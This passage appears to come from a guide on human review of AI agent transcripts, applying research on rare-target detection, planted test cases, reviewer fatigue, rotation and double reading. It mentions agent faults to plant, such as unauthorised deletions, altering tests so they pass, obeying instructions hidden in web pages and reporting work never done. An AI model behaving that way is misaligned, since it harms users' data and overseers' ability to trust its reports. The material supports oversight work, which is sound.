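None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes a benefit of that size. They also found no effect among younger women, in the first and last five cases of a batch, in the first batch of the day or in later ones. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems concealed that decision. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order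 group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which could have diluted a small effect.

The most likely explanation is that detection wasn't declining, so the new order had nothing to correct. Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. The share of women they called back did fall, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

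A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but many readers go straight to the next. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cancers they detected did not change, even counting cancers that appeared within three years of screening. The callback rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Readers chose their own breaks, so those who felt tired may have stopped. But callbacks and reading time also fell when the researchers compared sessions of similar length.

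Norwegian data are less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. After they adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists, the estimated hit rate fell from 88.6% at the tenth case of a sitting to 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th. They counted a miss only if the other radiologist reading the case had flagged the cancer, so these figures exclude cancers that both missed.

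In both countries, readers became faster and flagged less as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the English readers may have started with such a low threshold for flagging that they could drop many doubtful cases without detecting fewer cancers. If that is right, a transcript reader who flags something only a few times a year may be more likely to start missing real problems, because they have few doubtful flags to drop first.

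None of these studies involved reading long records, so they don't show exactly when a transcript reader should stop. They give little support for a compulsory break every 20 minutes, which would interrupt a reader after two transcripts, and they don't justify an eight-hour sitting. A reasonable starting point is sittings of up to an hour, spread over the week, with the reader free to stop sooner. The team should also set a weekly number of transcripts low enough that nobody has to rush, because the airport screeners' hit rate fell when they worked fast.

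Shuffling the transcripts is worthwhile, even though reversing the order did not help in breast screening. If the reader runs out of time, the unread transcripts will be a random selection rather than, say, every transcript from the agent at the bottom of the list. Shuffling also lets the team check for fatigue by comparing flags from the beginning and end of each sitting, although this comparison will need a lot of data.

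### What to ask the reader

Most reviewers are asked whether anything is wrong with an item, and the answer is nearly always no. Asking a different question can change how people search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people to choose the item in each picture that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and people often chose the target when there was one.

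People using this method select something from every picture, so a baggage screener who used it would have to stop every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this by adding a second step, in which people said whether the item they had chosen was a target, but the low-prevalence effect came back at that step. Asking for the closest match may improve the search, but someone still has to decide whether the match is a problem, and rarity can distort that decision too.

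Other attempts to force a more thorough search have also had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues cite experiments that made people wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Neither method removed the effect, so a timer that keeps each transcript open for ten minutes would be a weak safeguard. Filming people while they searched improved detection of common targets as well as rare ones, and the gap between them remained.

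For transcripts, the closest equivalent is to ask "What is the most doubtful thing the agent did, and why is it acceptable or not?" The reader answers in one or two sentences for every transcript and cites a message number. For example, a reader might write "Message 214: deleted the build folder. The user asked for a clean build in message 3, so this was allowed." A colleague can check this in a minute, whereas "no problems found" gives them nothing to check. If the reader judged it wrongly, the deletion is still on record for someone else to question.

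The case for written findings rests mostly on analogy. Dubois and colleagues recommend that AI scanners cite the relevant passage and explain their reasoning before giving a grade. This makes the scanners' answers easier to verify and reduces claims about things that aren't in the transcript. People may respond differently. They could start to write the same sentence every week, as hospital staff tick boxes for checks they have not done, or have a language model write the findings. Asking for a doubtful step in every transcript may also lead some readers to exaggerate trivial ones.

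If writing a finding adds three minutes to each ten-minute reading, the team can read only 38 transcripts in the time it used to spend on 50. A reader who already catches 80% of bad transcripts would then catch fewer in total, even if writing raised that rate to 100%, since 38 × 1 is less than 50 × 0.8. But if having to write keeps a reader from skimming, the extra time is worthwhile, because reading 38 transcripts and catching 80% of the bad ones finds about three times as many as skimming 50 and catching 20%.

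A team probably needs written findings if it has no evidence that its reviewers read carefully, but may not need them if it has good evidence. A compromise is to require them for the ten random transcripts, where no filter's flag guides the reader, and for a few others chosen after the reading is finished.

### When to end or replace a review

A review that rarely finds anything may no longer be worth the time. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad and the company replaces the model behind its agents every six months. A team that reads 50 random transcripts a week will spend about 217 hours on each model and have a 10% chance of catching a bad run before the model is replaced. The team could switch to a filtered sample, read many more transcripts, or stop reviewing and spend the time on limiting what the agents can delete.

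The estimate of one in 10,000 has to come from outside the review, because a poor reader or a broken script could also explain why the review finds nothing. The team should also consider what it learns from reading besides the problems it finds. Dubois and colleagues treat manual reading as a necessary step before building a scanner, and warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip it. A team that ends its weekly review could still read a batch by hand whenever the agents change substantially, to learn what its filter should look for.

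Before an automated check replaces the review, the team should run the two side by side for a while. The team can test the check on every problem the review has found, along with other kinds of known bad transcripts, to see which ones it misses. Someone will still need to follow up the check's flags and read a small random sample, so replacing the review usually reduces the reading but doesn't eliminate it.

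The owner can schedule a decision every six months on whether to keep, change or end the review, so that it doesn't continue out of habit or lapse by accident. If the owner decides to end it, they should record the person responsible, the reasons, the check that now covers the same risks, and the events that would restart the review, such as an agent gaining permission to delete customer data. The owner should switch off the alarm for missing reports only after telling everyone who relies on those reports.

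## Planting known bad cases

A reader who has found nothing for six months may be reading well or badly. One way to find out is to put a known bad transcript in the weekly batch and see whether the reader flags it. Planted cases can also keep a reader alert, because they make problems less rare. Most practical experience with planted cases comes from airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

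### Measuring readers and keeping them alert

Planted cases meant to keep a reader alert work only if they change the reader's behaviour. Those meant to measure a reader's performance should change it as little as possible, so they need a different design.

When a team plants many cases and tells the reader the result each time, the reader comes to expect problems and catches a larger share of the planted ones. If the team then stops planting, their score no longer describes how well they detect problems. The reader also learns from the feedback what planted cases look like, so the score can rise while detection of real problems stays the same.

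| | To measure the reader | To keep the reader alert |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of fault | A fair sample of the real ones | Every kind the reader should watch for |
| Difficulty | As hard as real cases | Mixed, with some that most readers find |
| Frequency | Low, over a long period | High enough to change what the reader expects |
| Feedback | Can wait | Soon after each decision |
| Reuse | Never | Possible after a long gap |

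A team can partly serve both purposes by keeping a reserve. If it plants 52 cases a year, it could use 39 for practice and have someone else write the other 13, using each of those only once. If the reader's score rises on the practice cases but not on the reserve, the reader has probably learned to recognise the practice cases. With only 13 reserve cases, the comparison will be rough.

### How airports plant false threats

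The airport system is called threat image projection, or TIP. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported on its introduction in the United States, where aviation officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent and keep a record of their responses. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now runs the country's airport screening, says in *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the images for the same two purposes, to keep officers attentive and to evaluate them individually.

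*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system worked at one European airport. The software picked 2.9% of bags at random (other airports use rates between 1% and 4%) and merged a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other forbidden item with the image of the bag. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the software immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspected the bag again without it; otherwise, staff searched the bag. The software recorded every fictional item as a hit or a miss.

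Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Screeners knew the system was monitoring them. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Screeners who scored higher on planted images also tended to find more real threats. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners over four years, and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real forbidden items past the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of those tests. Those with a planted-image score one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Earlier evidence was weaker. Buser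 and colleagues cite research that found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

The planted images were also easier than the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of them should not expect to find 90% of real weapons. The average score rose over the four years. Screeners could have improved through better training, experience or selection, or they could have become familiar with the images. The data cannot separate these explanations.

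There is less evidence that the system makes screeners better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that adopted it, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may improve their training or equipment at the same time. Performance data from US airports are secret, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether the images help there.

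### Whether planted targets help people find real ones

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four laboratory experiments with students. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among lopsided Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary pictures contained a T, and the students received no feedback on these pictures. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that all contained a T, and circled the T in red after each answer. In another condition, the 50 extra pictures came in a single group halfway through, and half of them contained a T.

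Both methods helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, and neither was clearly better. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. People also took longer to decide an ordinary picture was empty, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. Scattering the cases has the advantage that an organisation can track a reader's performance over time without interrupting their work.

The second experiment is the most important for choosing what to plant. In it, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. When every planted picture contained the same letter, students became much better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. They also improved at finding a letter that appeared in only a fifth of the planted pictures, though less than when it appeared in all of them.

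Eye tracking in the third experiment helped to explain this. Planting extra targets changed where the 32 students searched more than how long they kept searching. They found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without it. In empty pictures, they looked at about 16 or 17 of the 24 items either way, but they looked first at items resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but still missed stayed about the same.

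In the fourth experiment, half of the 81 students received no feedback on the planted pictures, so those pictures seemed just like the others. Planting still raised the overall hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the gain did not differ reliably between students who received feedback and those who did not. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people think targets are more common.

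They still recommend feedback, particularly on misses. Without it, people missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target they don't notice can't change what they expect. The letter that appeared in only a fifth of the planted pictures became easier to find only for people who received feedback. That group also did better overall, but its advantage was not reliably larger when the researchers planted targets, so some of it may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

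The experiments used simple letters and very frequent planted cases. In the last three, planting doubled the share of pictures with a target from 20% to 40%. A transcript team that plants one case a week raises the share of bad transcripts to only about 2%, so it should not count on the same gain of six to eight percentage points in its hit rate. Even a 7.6-point gain would add only 0.2 finds a year, because a year's sample contains just 2.6 real problems. Planting could help much more if it got a skimming reviewer to read properly, since raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% would add about 1.6 finds a year.

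### When catching more also means more false alarms

The planted letters improved detection without causing more false alarms, but people rarely mistake an L for a T once they look at it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which the images were harder to judge and planting had a drawback. The 290 participants used DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They judged whether a white blood cell was a blast cell, which in this test meant a cancerous one.

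A third of the images were known cases. Users learned the correct answer immediately after judging one, and their results on these cases determined who won the prizes of up to $30. The other two thirds, mixed in with the known cases, represented the real work. Exactly 20% of them showed blast cells, and users got no feedback on them. Among the known cases, 20% showed blast cells for some users and 50% did for others.

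When 20% of the known cases were blast cells, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the real work and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, so their mistakes were split much more evenly between the two. This happened both when users answered yes or no and when they estimated a probability. The change in the known cases raised the share of blast cells among all the cells users saw from 20% to 30% (1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 20%).

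A less strict criterion would produce this result. Expectation may not be the only reason, because the prizes depended on the known cases, and users had more to gain from answering yes when half of those cases were blast cells. The experiment also started from a prevalence of 20%, 200 times the rate in the running example.

A transcript reader has to find the suspicious line, as in the letter task, and then decide whether the agent had permission, which is more like judging a doubtful cell. Planting may therefore produce some extra false alarms, but it is usually still worthwhile. If the attentive reader's false alarm rate rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, colleagues would have to look into about 2.6 more flags a year.

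### Writing realistic cases

The best source of planted cases is the team's own history. A writer can take a problem that the review or a customer found and change the names, files and dates so that the reader doesn't recognise it. If the team has few real examples, it can try to produce some. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents with tasks they cannot complete, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted. If the agent pretends to have completed the task, the team has a transcript of real misconduct to plant.

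The writer can also edit an ordinary transcript, but then has to change every later message that depends on the edit. Otherwise, if the edit makes the agent delete a folder in message 214 and the folder still appears in a file listing in message 230, a careful reader may notice the contradiction before the misconduct. Before using the case, the team can mix it with several untouched transcripts and ask a colleague which one looks edited.

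Airports have the same problem, because software sometimes places a fictional weapon where no real one would be. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters by having 83 professional screeners inspect images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, such as a bomb askew in a tray where a laptop, a watch and a belt were all straight. Screeners found these threats more easily, but by the study's estimate, correcting the angle in every such image would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

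In other images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. This did not make the threat easier to find, perhaps because screeners notice that the image is impossible only after they have spotted the threat.

The surroundings made a bigger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, uncluttered baggage, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a system that often puts weapons in nearly empty trays overstates how well screeners detect weapons. Visible faults were also less common in cluttered images, appearing in 6% of images of at least medium complexity, compared with 24% of all images.

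Teams that review transcripts should similarly put many of their planted faults in long, messy runs. A short transcript is easier to write and check, but a reader who finds an unauthorised deletion among 40 messages may still miss one among 4,000. Small imperfections in a planted case may matter more in text than in X-rays, since a reader can search for a file name and find every contradiction.

Some airports use complete images of bags that already contain a threat. Staff can inspect these in advance and discard the unrealistic ones. They can also add complete images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. A team that reviews transcripts can measure false alarms in the same way, by planting runs that look alarming but are fine, such as one in which an agent deletes a customer's folder because the customer asked it to. Without such runs, readers could score well by flagging every deletion.

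### Covering several kinds of fault

People in the letter experiment got no better at finding a target that the researchers never planted, so a team that plants only examples of deleted files shouldn't expect its reader to get better at noticing leaked passwords. The team needs a list of the most harmful faults to plant. For coding agents, this might include deleting data without permission, exposing a password, altering a test so that it passes, obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and reporting work the agent never did.

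Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommend a large library of threats that represents the items screeners need to detect. The planted cases don't have to match real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others in which people searched for guns and knives, and planting helped even though the planted weapons were different examples from the real ones.

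Planting more kinds of fault makes each kind less frequent. If a team plants one case a week and rotates through five kinds, the reader sees each kind about ten times a year, or in 0.4% of transcripts. That may be too rare to change the reader's expectations about any one kind. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples might help people find everything in a broader category, such as weapons, but they did not test this.

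No list of faults will include the ones nobody has thought of. The team can set aside a few planted cases a year for unusual faults that it never repeats, so that readers don't come to expect every problem to fit one of five patterns. Different people should write these cases, because they will have different ideas about what could go wrong.

### Choosing how many to plant

The team can keep the weekly batch at 50 and replace some real transcripts with planted ones. The share of bad transcripts that the reader sees is then

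experienced prevalence = [planted + (50 − planted) × 0.001] / 50

where "planted" is the average number of planted bad cases a week.

| Planted bad cases | Experienced prevalence | Planted cases for each real bad one | Real transcripts the reader gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| One every four weeks | 0.6% | 5 | 0.5% |
| One a week | 2.1% | 20 | 2% |
| Five a week | 10.1% | 111 | 10% |

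One planted case a week is a reasonable starting point and is within the range that airports use. Reviewers would spend about nine hours a year reading these cases. If each case takes an hour to write and check, the team would spend another 52 hours a year, compared with about 430 hours for the review itself.

There is no direct evidence that raising prevalence from 0.1% to 2% makes a transcript reader more alert. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because radiologists still missed many of the inserted cancers even though the insertions roughly tripled the prevalence. The radiologists received no feedback during the study, so it did not test planting as a remedy. Even five planted cases a week would raise the team's prevalence only to the level at which the first letter experiment began.

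A team that mainly wants to make readers more alert could plant more cases for a trial period and see whether that helps. If it mainly wants to measure their performance, it can keep to one case a week, but it will need many months to get a reliable score for an individual reader.

The number of planted cases should vary from week to week. If the reader knows that every batch contains exactly one, they can relax as soon as they find it. The script can instead give each of the 50 places an independent 2% chance of holding a planted case, so that finding one doesn't change the chance that the rest of the batch contains another. About 36% of weeks will then have no planted cases, 37% will have one and the rest will have two or more.

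### Keeping the cases secret

Testing laboratories distinguish announced proficiency tests from blind ones, which are disguised as ordinary work. Because analysts don't know they are being checked, a blind test comes closer than an announced one to measuring what they do on a normal day. In the mammography study, radiologists missed more than twice as large a share of cancers in their normal work as in an announced laboratory session, although cancer was also far more common in the laboratory.

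According to GAO's 2016 audit *Aviation Security*, TSA staff at US airports ran covert tests in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. When the agency then hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, officers did worse, so the earlier results had probably overstated their performance.

TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. They had already noticed that some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find people to carry the items whom the officers would not recognise. One small airport turned to new employees, the National Guard and other agencies. The gap between local and contractor results later narrowed, which TSA attributed to better communication with local managers. The scores are classified, so outsiders cannot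 tell how large the gap was. The contractor may also have differed from local staff in other ways.

A reader may recognize a planted transcript from its file name, its creation date, an unfamiliar customer or the writer's habits. In a small team, the writer and reader may also share an office. It helps to borrow cases from another team, and to have the script choose from a library so that even the writer doesn't know which week a case will appear. The list of planted cases should be kept where the reader cannot search. If a reader suddenly starts catching every planted case, the team should check for a leak before concluding that the reader has improved.

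### What happens when the reader flags one

With one planted case a week, about 20 of every 21 bad transcripts the reader sees are planted. A reader who finds a wiped customer database could therefore reasonably guess that it is a test, and acting on that guess would be disastrous if the wipe were real. The reader should have no option to mark a flag as a probable test, and should report every problem as urgently as if it were real.

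Someone still has to remove the planted cases before they reach the people who investigate problems. Otherwise, those people would receive about 20 fictional incidents for every real one and might learn to ignore the reader. The team can appoint a keeper, who holds the list and handles flags as follows:

1. The reader sends every flag to the keeper, who checks it against the list straight away.
2. If the case is planted, the keeper tells the reader, records a hit and closes the flag.
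3. If it isn't on the list, the keeper passes the flag on immediately.
4. If the keeper or a deputy doesn't respond within a set time, such as an hour, the flag automatically goes to the investigators as a real one.
5. When the reader has finished the batch, the keeper shows them any planted case they missed and the message that should have made them suspicious.

The keeper should wait to reveal misses until the end of the batch, because a reader who learns of one halfway through might go back and change earlier answers. The reader doesn't need a message each time they correctly pass a fine transcript, because Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated confirmation that nothing was there may make people more reluctant to flag.

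Feedback can also reassure people too much. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through the projection system may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that the threat they flagged was not planted, so they advise airports to keep running covert tests with real items. In a transcript review, any flag that is not on the list of planted cases must be investigated. The keeper should also never tell the reader partway through a batch that they have found all the planted cases.

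After the review, the keeper removes planted cases from the log, the incident count and any data that engineers use to improve the agents or train an automated monitor. If the keeper forgot, anyone reading the log would think that 2% of the company's runs were bad instead of 0.1%. When a planted case is an edited version of a run from that week's sample, someone also has to read the original, because it might contain a real problem. Airport screeners look at the bag again for the same reason.

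### Keeping the planting itself from lapsing

A planting programme can stop working without anyone noticing, just like the review it is supposed to test. GAO found that TSA had switched off threat image projection on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible. Many older machines could not send their results automatically, and some airports did not send them by hand. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, so it could not be sure that officers with low scores were getting the extra training they needed.

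After the audit recommended that airports submit complete results, TSA issued a directive and a handbook in October 2016 with new procedures for using the system and collecting data, according to GAO. An earlier audit, GAO (2014), had found a similar weakness in checkpoint drills with mock bombs. TSA required airports to hold the drills but did not enforce the requirement, so it failed to collect data it could have used to assess officers' performance.

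A transcript team can count the planted cases that reach the reader and raise an alarm if none arrive for four weeks. If an average of one arrives each week, a gap that long would occur by chance in only about 2% of four-week periods, so it is more likely that the script has failed or the library is empty.

The library also needs upkeep. TSA may replace an image with a harder one if nearly all officers spot it, and staff check whether an image is unrealistically difficult if most officers miss it. A transcript team will have too few results to judge most cases this way, but it can ask readers whether a missed case was fair and retire any case they recognise.

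### Consent and trust

Planting cases involves some deception, and the reviewer is the person most likely to feel deceived. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", recognise that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and warn that an employer could use the data for purposes other than better oversight, such as performance evaluation. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted cases has a reason to study old ones, trade hints with colleagues and ignore any problem that the team is unlikely to plant.

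A team can tell its readers that it plants cases, roughly how often, who sees the results and how long it keeps them, without revealing which cases are planted. The airport screeners knew that fictional threats would appear, and the radiologists in the mammography study had agreed to take part. Announcing the programme may help, since readers who know that any transcript could be planted have a reason to read all of them. If readers discovered a secret programme, they might reasonably wonder what else the team was hiding.

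Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. These responses are easier to defend than punishment, because a miss may come from fatigue, an excessive workload or a badly written case. A few misses are also weak evidence about one person. But if nothing follows from a low score, the team will keep relying on a review it knows is failing. The owner should at least discuss the misses with the reader and, if they continue, reduce the workload or find another reader.

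The stakes of a test can also affect performance. TSA officers told the agency that parts of their annual certification test, which they must pass to keep their jobs, caused unnecessary anxiety that affected how they did. In 2015 TSA spread the test over the year and allowed practice runs before the scored attempt at practical skills. Officials said pass rates improved, although practice alone could have caused this.

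New readers could have a month of planted cases that don't count towards any score, to learn what serious problems look like and how to report them. The team should tell them that such problems are much rarer in real work, so that they don't stop looking when they later find few.

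## Rotating readers and reading in pairs

If a reader starts to miss planted cases, the team can give the review to someone else or ask a second person to read the same transcripts. The team can also do either routinely, before anyone's attention slips.

### What a new reader changes

Rotation addresses problems that build up the longer a reader does the job. Long-serving readers have got used to the transcripts and come to trust the agent, and they may be friends with the engineers who built it, so rotation replaces them with newcomers who have none of this history.

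But problems are just as rare for a new reader, and anyone who stays long will learn to expect no findings. Rotation also can't fix a script that leaves out an agent, or a workload so heavy that everyone skims.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating the people who review AI-written code, but they did not test the idea. The best evidence comes from inspectors who visit the same premises repeatedly.

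### Factories and restaurants

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors all worked for one large company and checked whether suppliers to multinational brands broke rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare visits to the same site.

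Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations (6.2, compared with the sample average of 6.5) when at least one member had audited the factory before. This estimate accounts for factories' tendency to improve over successive audits, with a fourth audit yielding about 2.8 fewer violations than a first. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors focus on the areas where they found problems last time, and may come to see things as the managers do.

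The effect is small. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, so the auditor's independence seems to have mattered more than whether the auditor was new to the factory. A transcript review has a similar weakness if the reader reports to the manager whose agent is under review, and rotating the job among that manager's staff would not remove it.

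Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a larger effect among restaurant inspectors in Florida. A new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit. They also found that inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones, and they think this is the likely reason.

Inspectors also differ in strictness, which can be mistaken for an effect of bringing in someone new. If an inspector who typically records five violations hands over to one who typically records eight, the count rises by 60% even if the new inspector is no more attentive. Jin and Lee adjusted for these differences, so their study is the clearest evidence that new inspectors find more because they are new.

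Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself but did not adjust for each auditor's strictness. If lenient auditors returned to the same factories more often, part of the 4% would be due to their leniency. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Reporting more violations does not always make an inspection better. Short and colleagues cite earlier work on government inspectors, in which beginners tended to report everything because they lacked the confidence to judge which violations mattered. A new transcript reader may similarly flag harmless deletions that an experienced colleague would pass.

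### Company accounts

Evidence on financial audits is mixed. An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts, and some countries require a new partner after a fixed number of years. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections to a company's accounts that result from an audit. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in an incoming partner's first year, and were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year.

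Fresh eyes cannot explain the rise in adjustments in the departing partner's last year. The partner may take more care because a successor will soon go through the same client's accounts. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports no sign that these adjustments were reversed the following year, which suggests that they were sound corrections and not simply a disagreement between the two partners.

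The study separates the effect of fresh eyes from differences between partners less directly than Jin and Lee's does. But the rule forces both strict and lenient partners to move on, so their differences should roughly balance out over many handovers.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found little benefit from rotating lead audit partners in the United States, where a partner can lead a client's audit for at most five years. They followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms through 3,852 changes of lead partner from 2008 to 2014. They compared each client with itself over time, using measures such as unusual accounting entries, corrections to past accounts, and faults the audit regulator found in inspections.

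On average, quality did not decline during a partner's term and showed little sign of improving after a change. However, companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived, perhaps because newcomers uncovered old errors. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports that another US study, co-written by Robert Whited, found no improvement in the first year or two after rotation.

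The Chinese and American results may both be right. Adjustments measure the errors auditors catch, whereas most of the American measures describe the accounts after the audit. Gipper and colleagues also suggest that five years may be too short for quality to slip in a country where auditors face strict oversight and a serious risk of lawsuits. Few transcript readers work under such pressure, so their attention may fade sooner.

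### What a change of reader costs

New audit partners need time to learn about a client. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours were substantially higher in a partner's first year with a client and then fell steadily. When a client changed its whole audit firm, the regulator was more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit, probably because the new auditors did not yet know the client.

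Transcript readers lose context in the same way. An experienced reader knows that the agent clears its build folder every night and that nobody has given it permission to touch customer records. A newcomer may flag the nightly cleanup but pass a deletion of customer records. A reader who will hold the job for only six weeks may also feel little responsibility for fixing a flaw in the sampling script. A flag can get lost during a handover if each reader thinks the other is following it up.

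Inexperience can easily outweigh the benefit of fresh eyes. Short and colleagues estimate that a factory audit team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Each extra training course completed by the best-trained member added about 0.14 reported violations, so two courses had about the same effect as having no returning auditor on the team. Moving experienced readers between agents therefore makes more sense than replacing them with beginners.

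The length of a term is a compromise between the cost of learning and the loss of attention. Let L be the total detection a newcomer loses while learning, in percentage points multiplied by months, and let d be the number of points by which habituation lowers the hit rate each month. Over a term of m months, the average loss is

L/m + dm/2

which is smallest when m = √(2L/d).

For example, a newcomer who catches 20 points fewer for the first two months has an L of 40. If a reader loses two points a month to habituation, the best term is √40, or about 6.3 months. Having the new reader work alongside the old one should reduce L, and the last column of the table assumes it halves L.

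| Length of term | Average loss in hit rate, no overlap | Average loss, with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 points | 10 points |
| 6 months | 13 points | 9 points |
| 12 months | 15 points | 14 points |
| 24 months | 26 points | 25 points |

These inputs are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured either quantity for transcript readers. Six months is still a reasonable starting point, because the square root means even a bad guess changes the answer only moderately. If attention faded four times as fast, the best term without overlap would be about three months, and if it faded a quarter as fast, about 13 months.

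Audit firms seem to have outgoing and incoming partners overlap on larger and more complex clients. Gipper and colleagues found that total partner hours on these audits were relatively high in the outgoing partner's final year, and that the new partner's hours did not jump as they did at smaller clients. This fits accounts of incoming partners "shadowing" the person they will replace.

### Two readers on the same transcript

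If two readers each independently miss 40% of bad transcripts, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The pair therefore catches 84%, if the team investigates every transcript that either reader flags. Adding the second reader doubles the reading time and nearly doubles the false alarms, but at the attentive reader's rate that is only about 2.6 more false alarms a year.

Real pairs are likely to do worse, because the transcripts that defeat one reader tend to defeat the other. Imagine that half the bad transcripts are easy, with a 10% miss rate, and half are hard, with a 70% miss rate. Each reader still misses 40% overall. But together they miss 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25%. For two equally skilled readers,

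share missed by both = m² + v

where m is the average miss rate and v is the variance of the miss rate between transcripts, here 0.09.

Some shared causes of error come from the readers rather than the transcript. Both readers have learned that problems are rare, and both may rely on the same list of known faults. Each may also take less care because the other is reading too. In the worst case, the second reader misses everything the first misses, and the pair still catches only 60%.

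According to Becker and colleagues, laboratory results are mixed on whether having two people search reduces the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and others found that it did, while Wolfe and others found that it did not. Becker and colleagues add that double reading may be too expensive for real workplaces even if it helps.

Reading in pairs has another drawback for a team that samples at random, because a second reader usually finds more problems by reading different transcripts. Two people who each catch 60% of bad transcripts would find about 2.2 a year if they both read the same 50 a week, even if their errors were independent. If each read a different 50, they would find about 3.1.

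Breast screening programmes have good reason to read each mammogram twice, since every woman needs an answer about her own. A team reviewing transcripts may have a similar reason when it must decide about particular runs, such as every run that involved customers' payment details. Otherwise, a second reading is mainly useful as a check on the first reader.

### Why a majority vote can make things worse

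Companies that pay people to label data often collect several answers for each item and keep the majority answer. Epping and colleagues tested this method on rare targets, using data from an earlier experiment. The task was again to spot cancerous blood cells. The researchers told the student participants how common these cells would be in each set but gave them no feedback in the main part of the experiment.

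When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. Epping and colleagues then picked seven students' answers at random for each picture, took the majority answer, and repeated the process 100 times. The majority missed a larger share of the cancerous cells than individuals did, and that share rose as the group grew from one student to seven. In sets where a quarter or half of the cells were cancerous, voting reduced misses.

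The reason is that voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each person independently catches a share p of the bad items, a majority of three catches

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than p whenever p is below one half. At the students' 48.9%, the loss is slight, but it is severe for people who skim.

| Each reader catches | Majority of three catches | Any one of three catches |
|---|---|---|
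| 20% | 10% | 49% |
| 48.9% | 48.4% | 87% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

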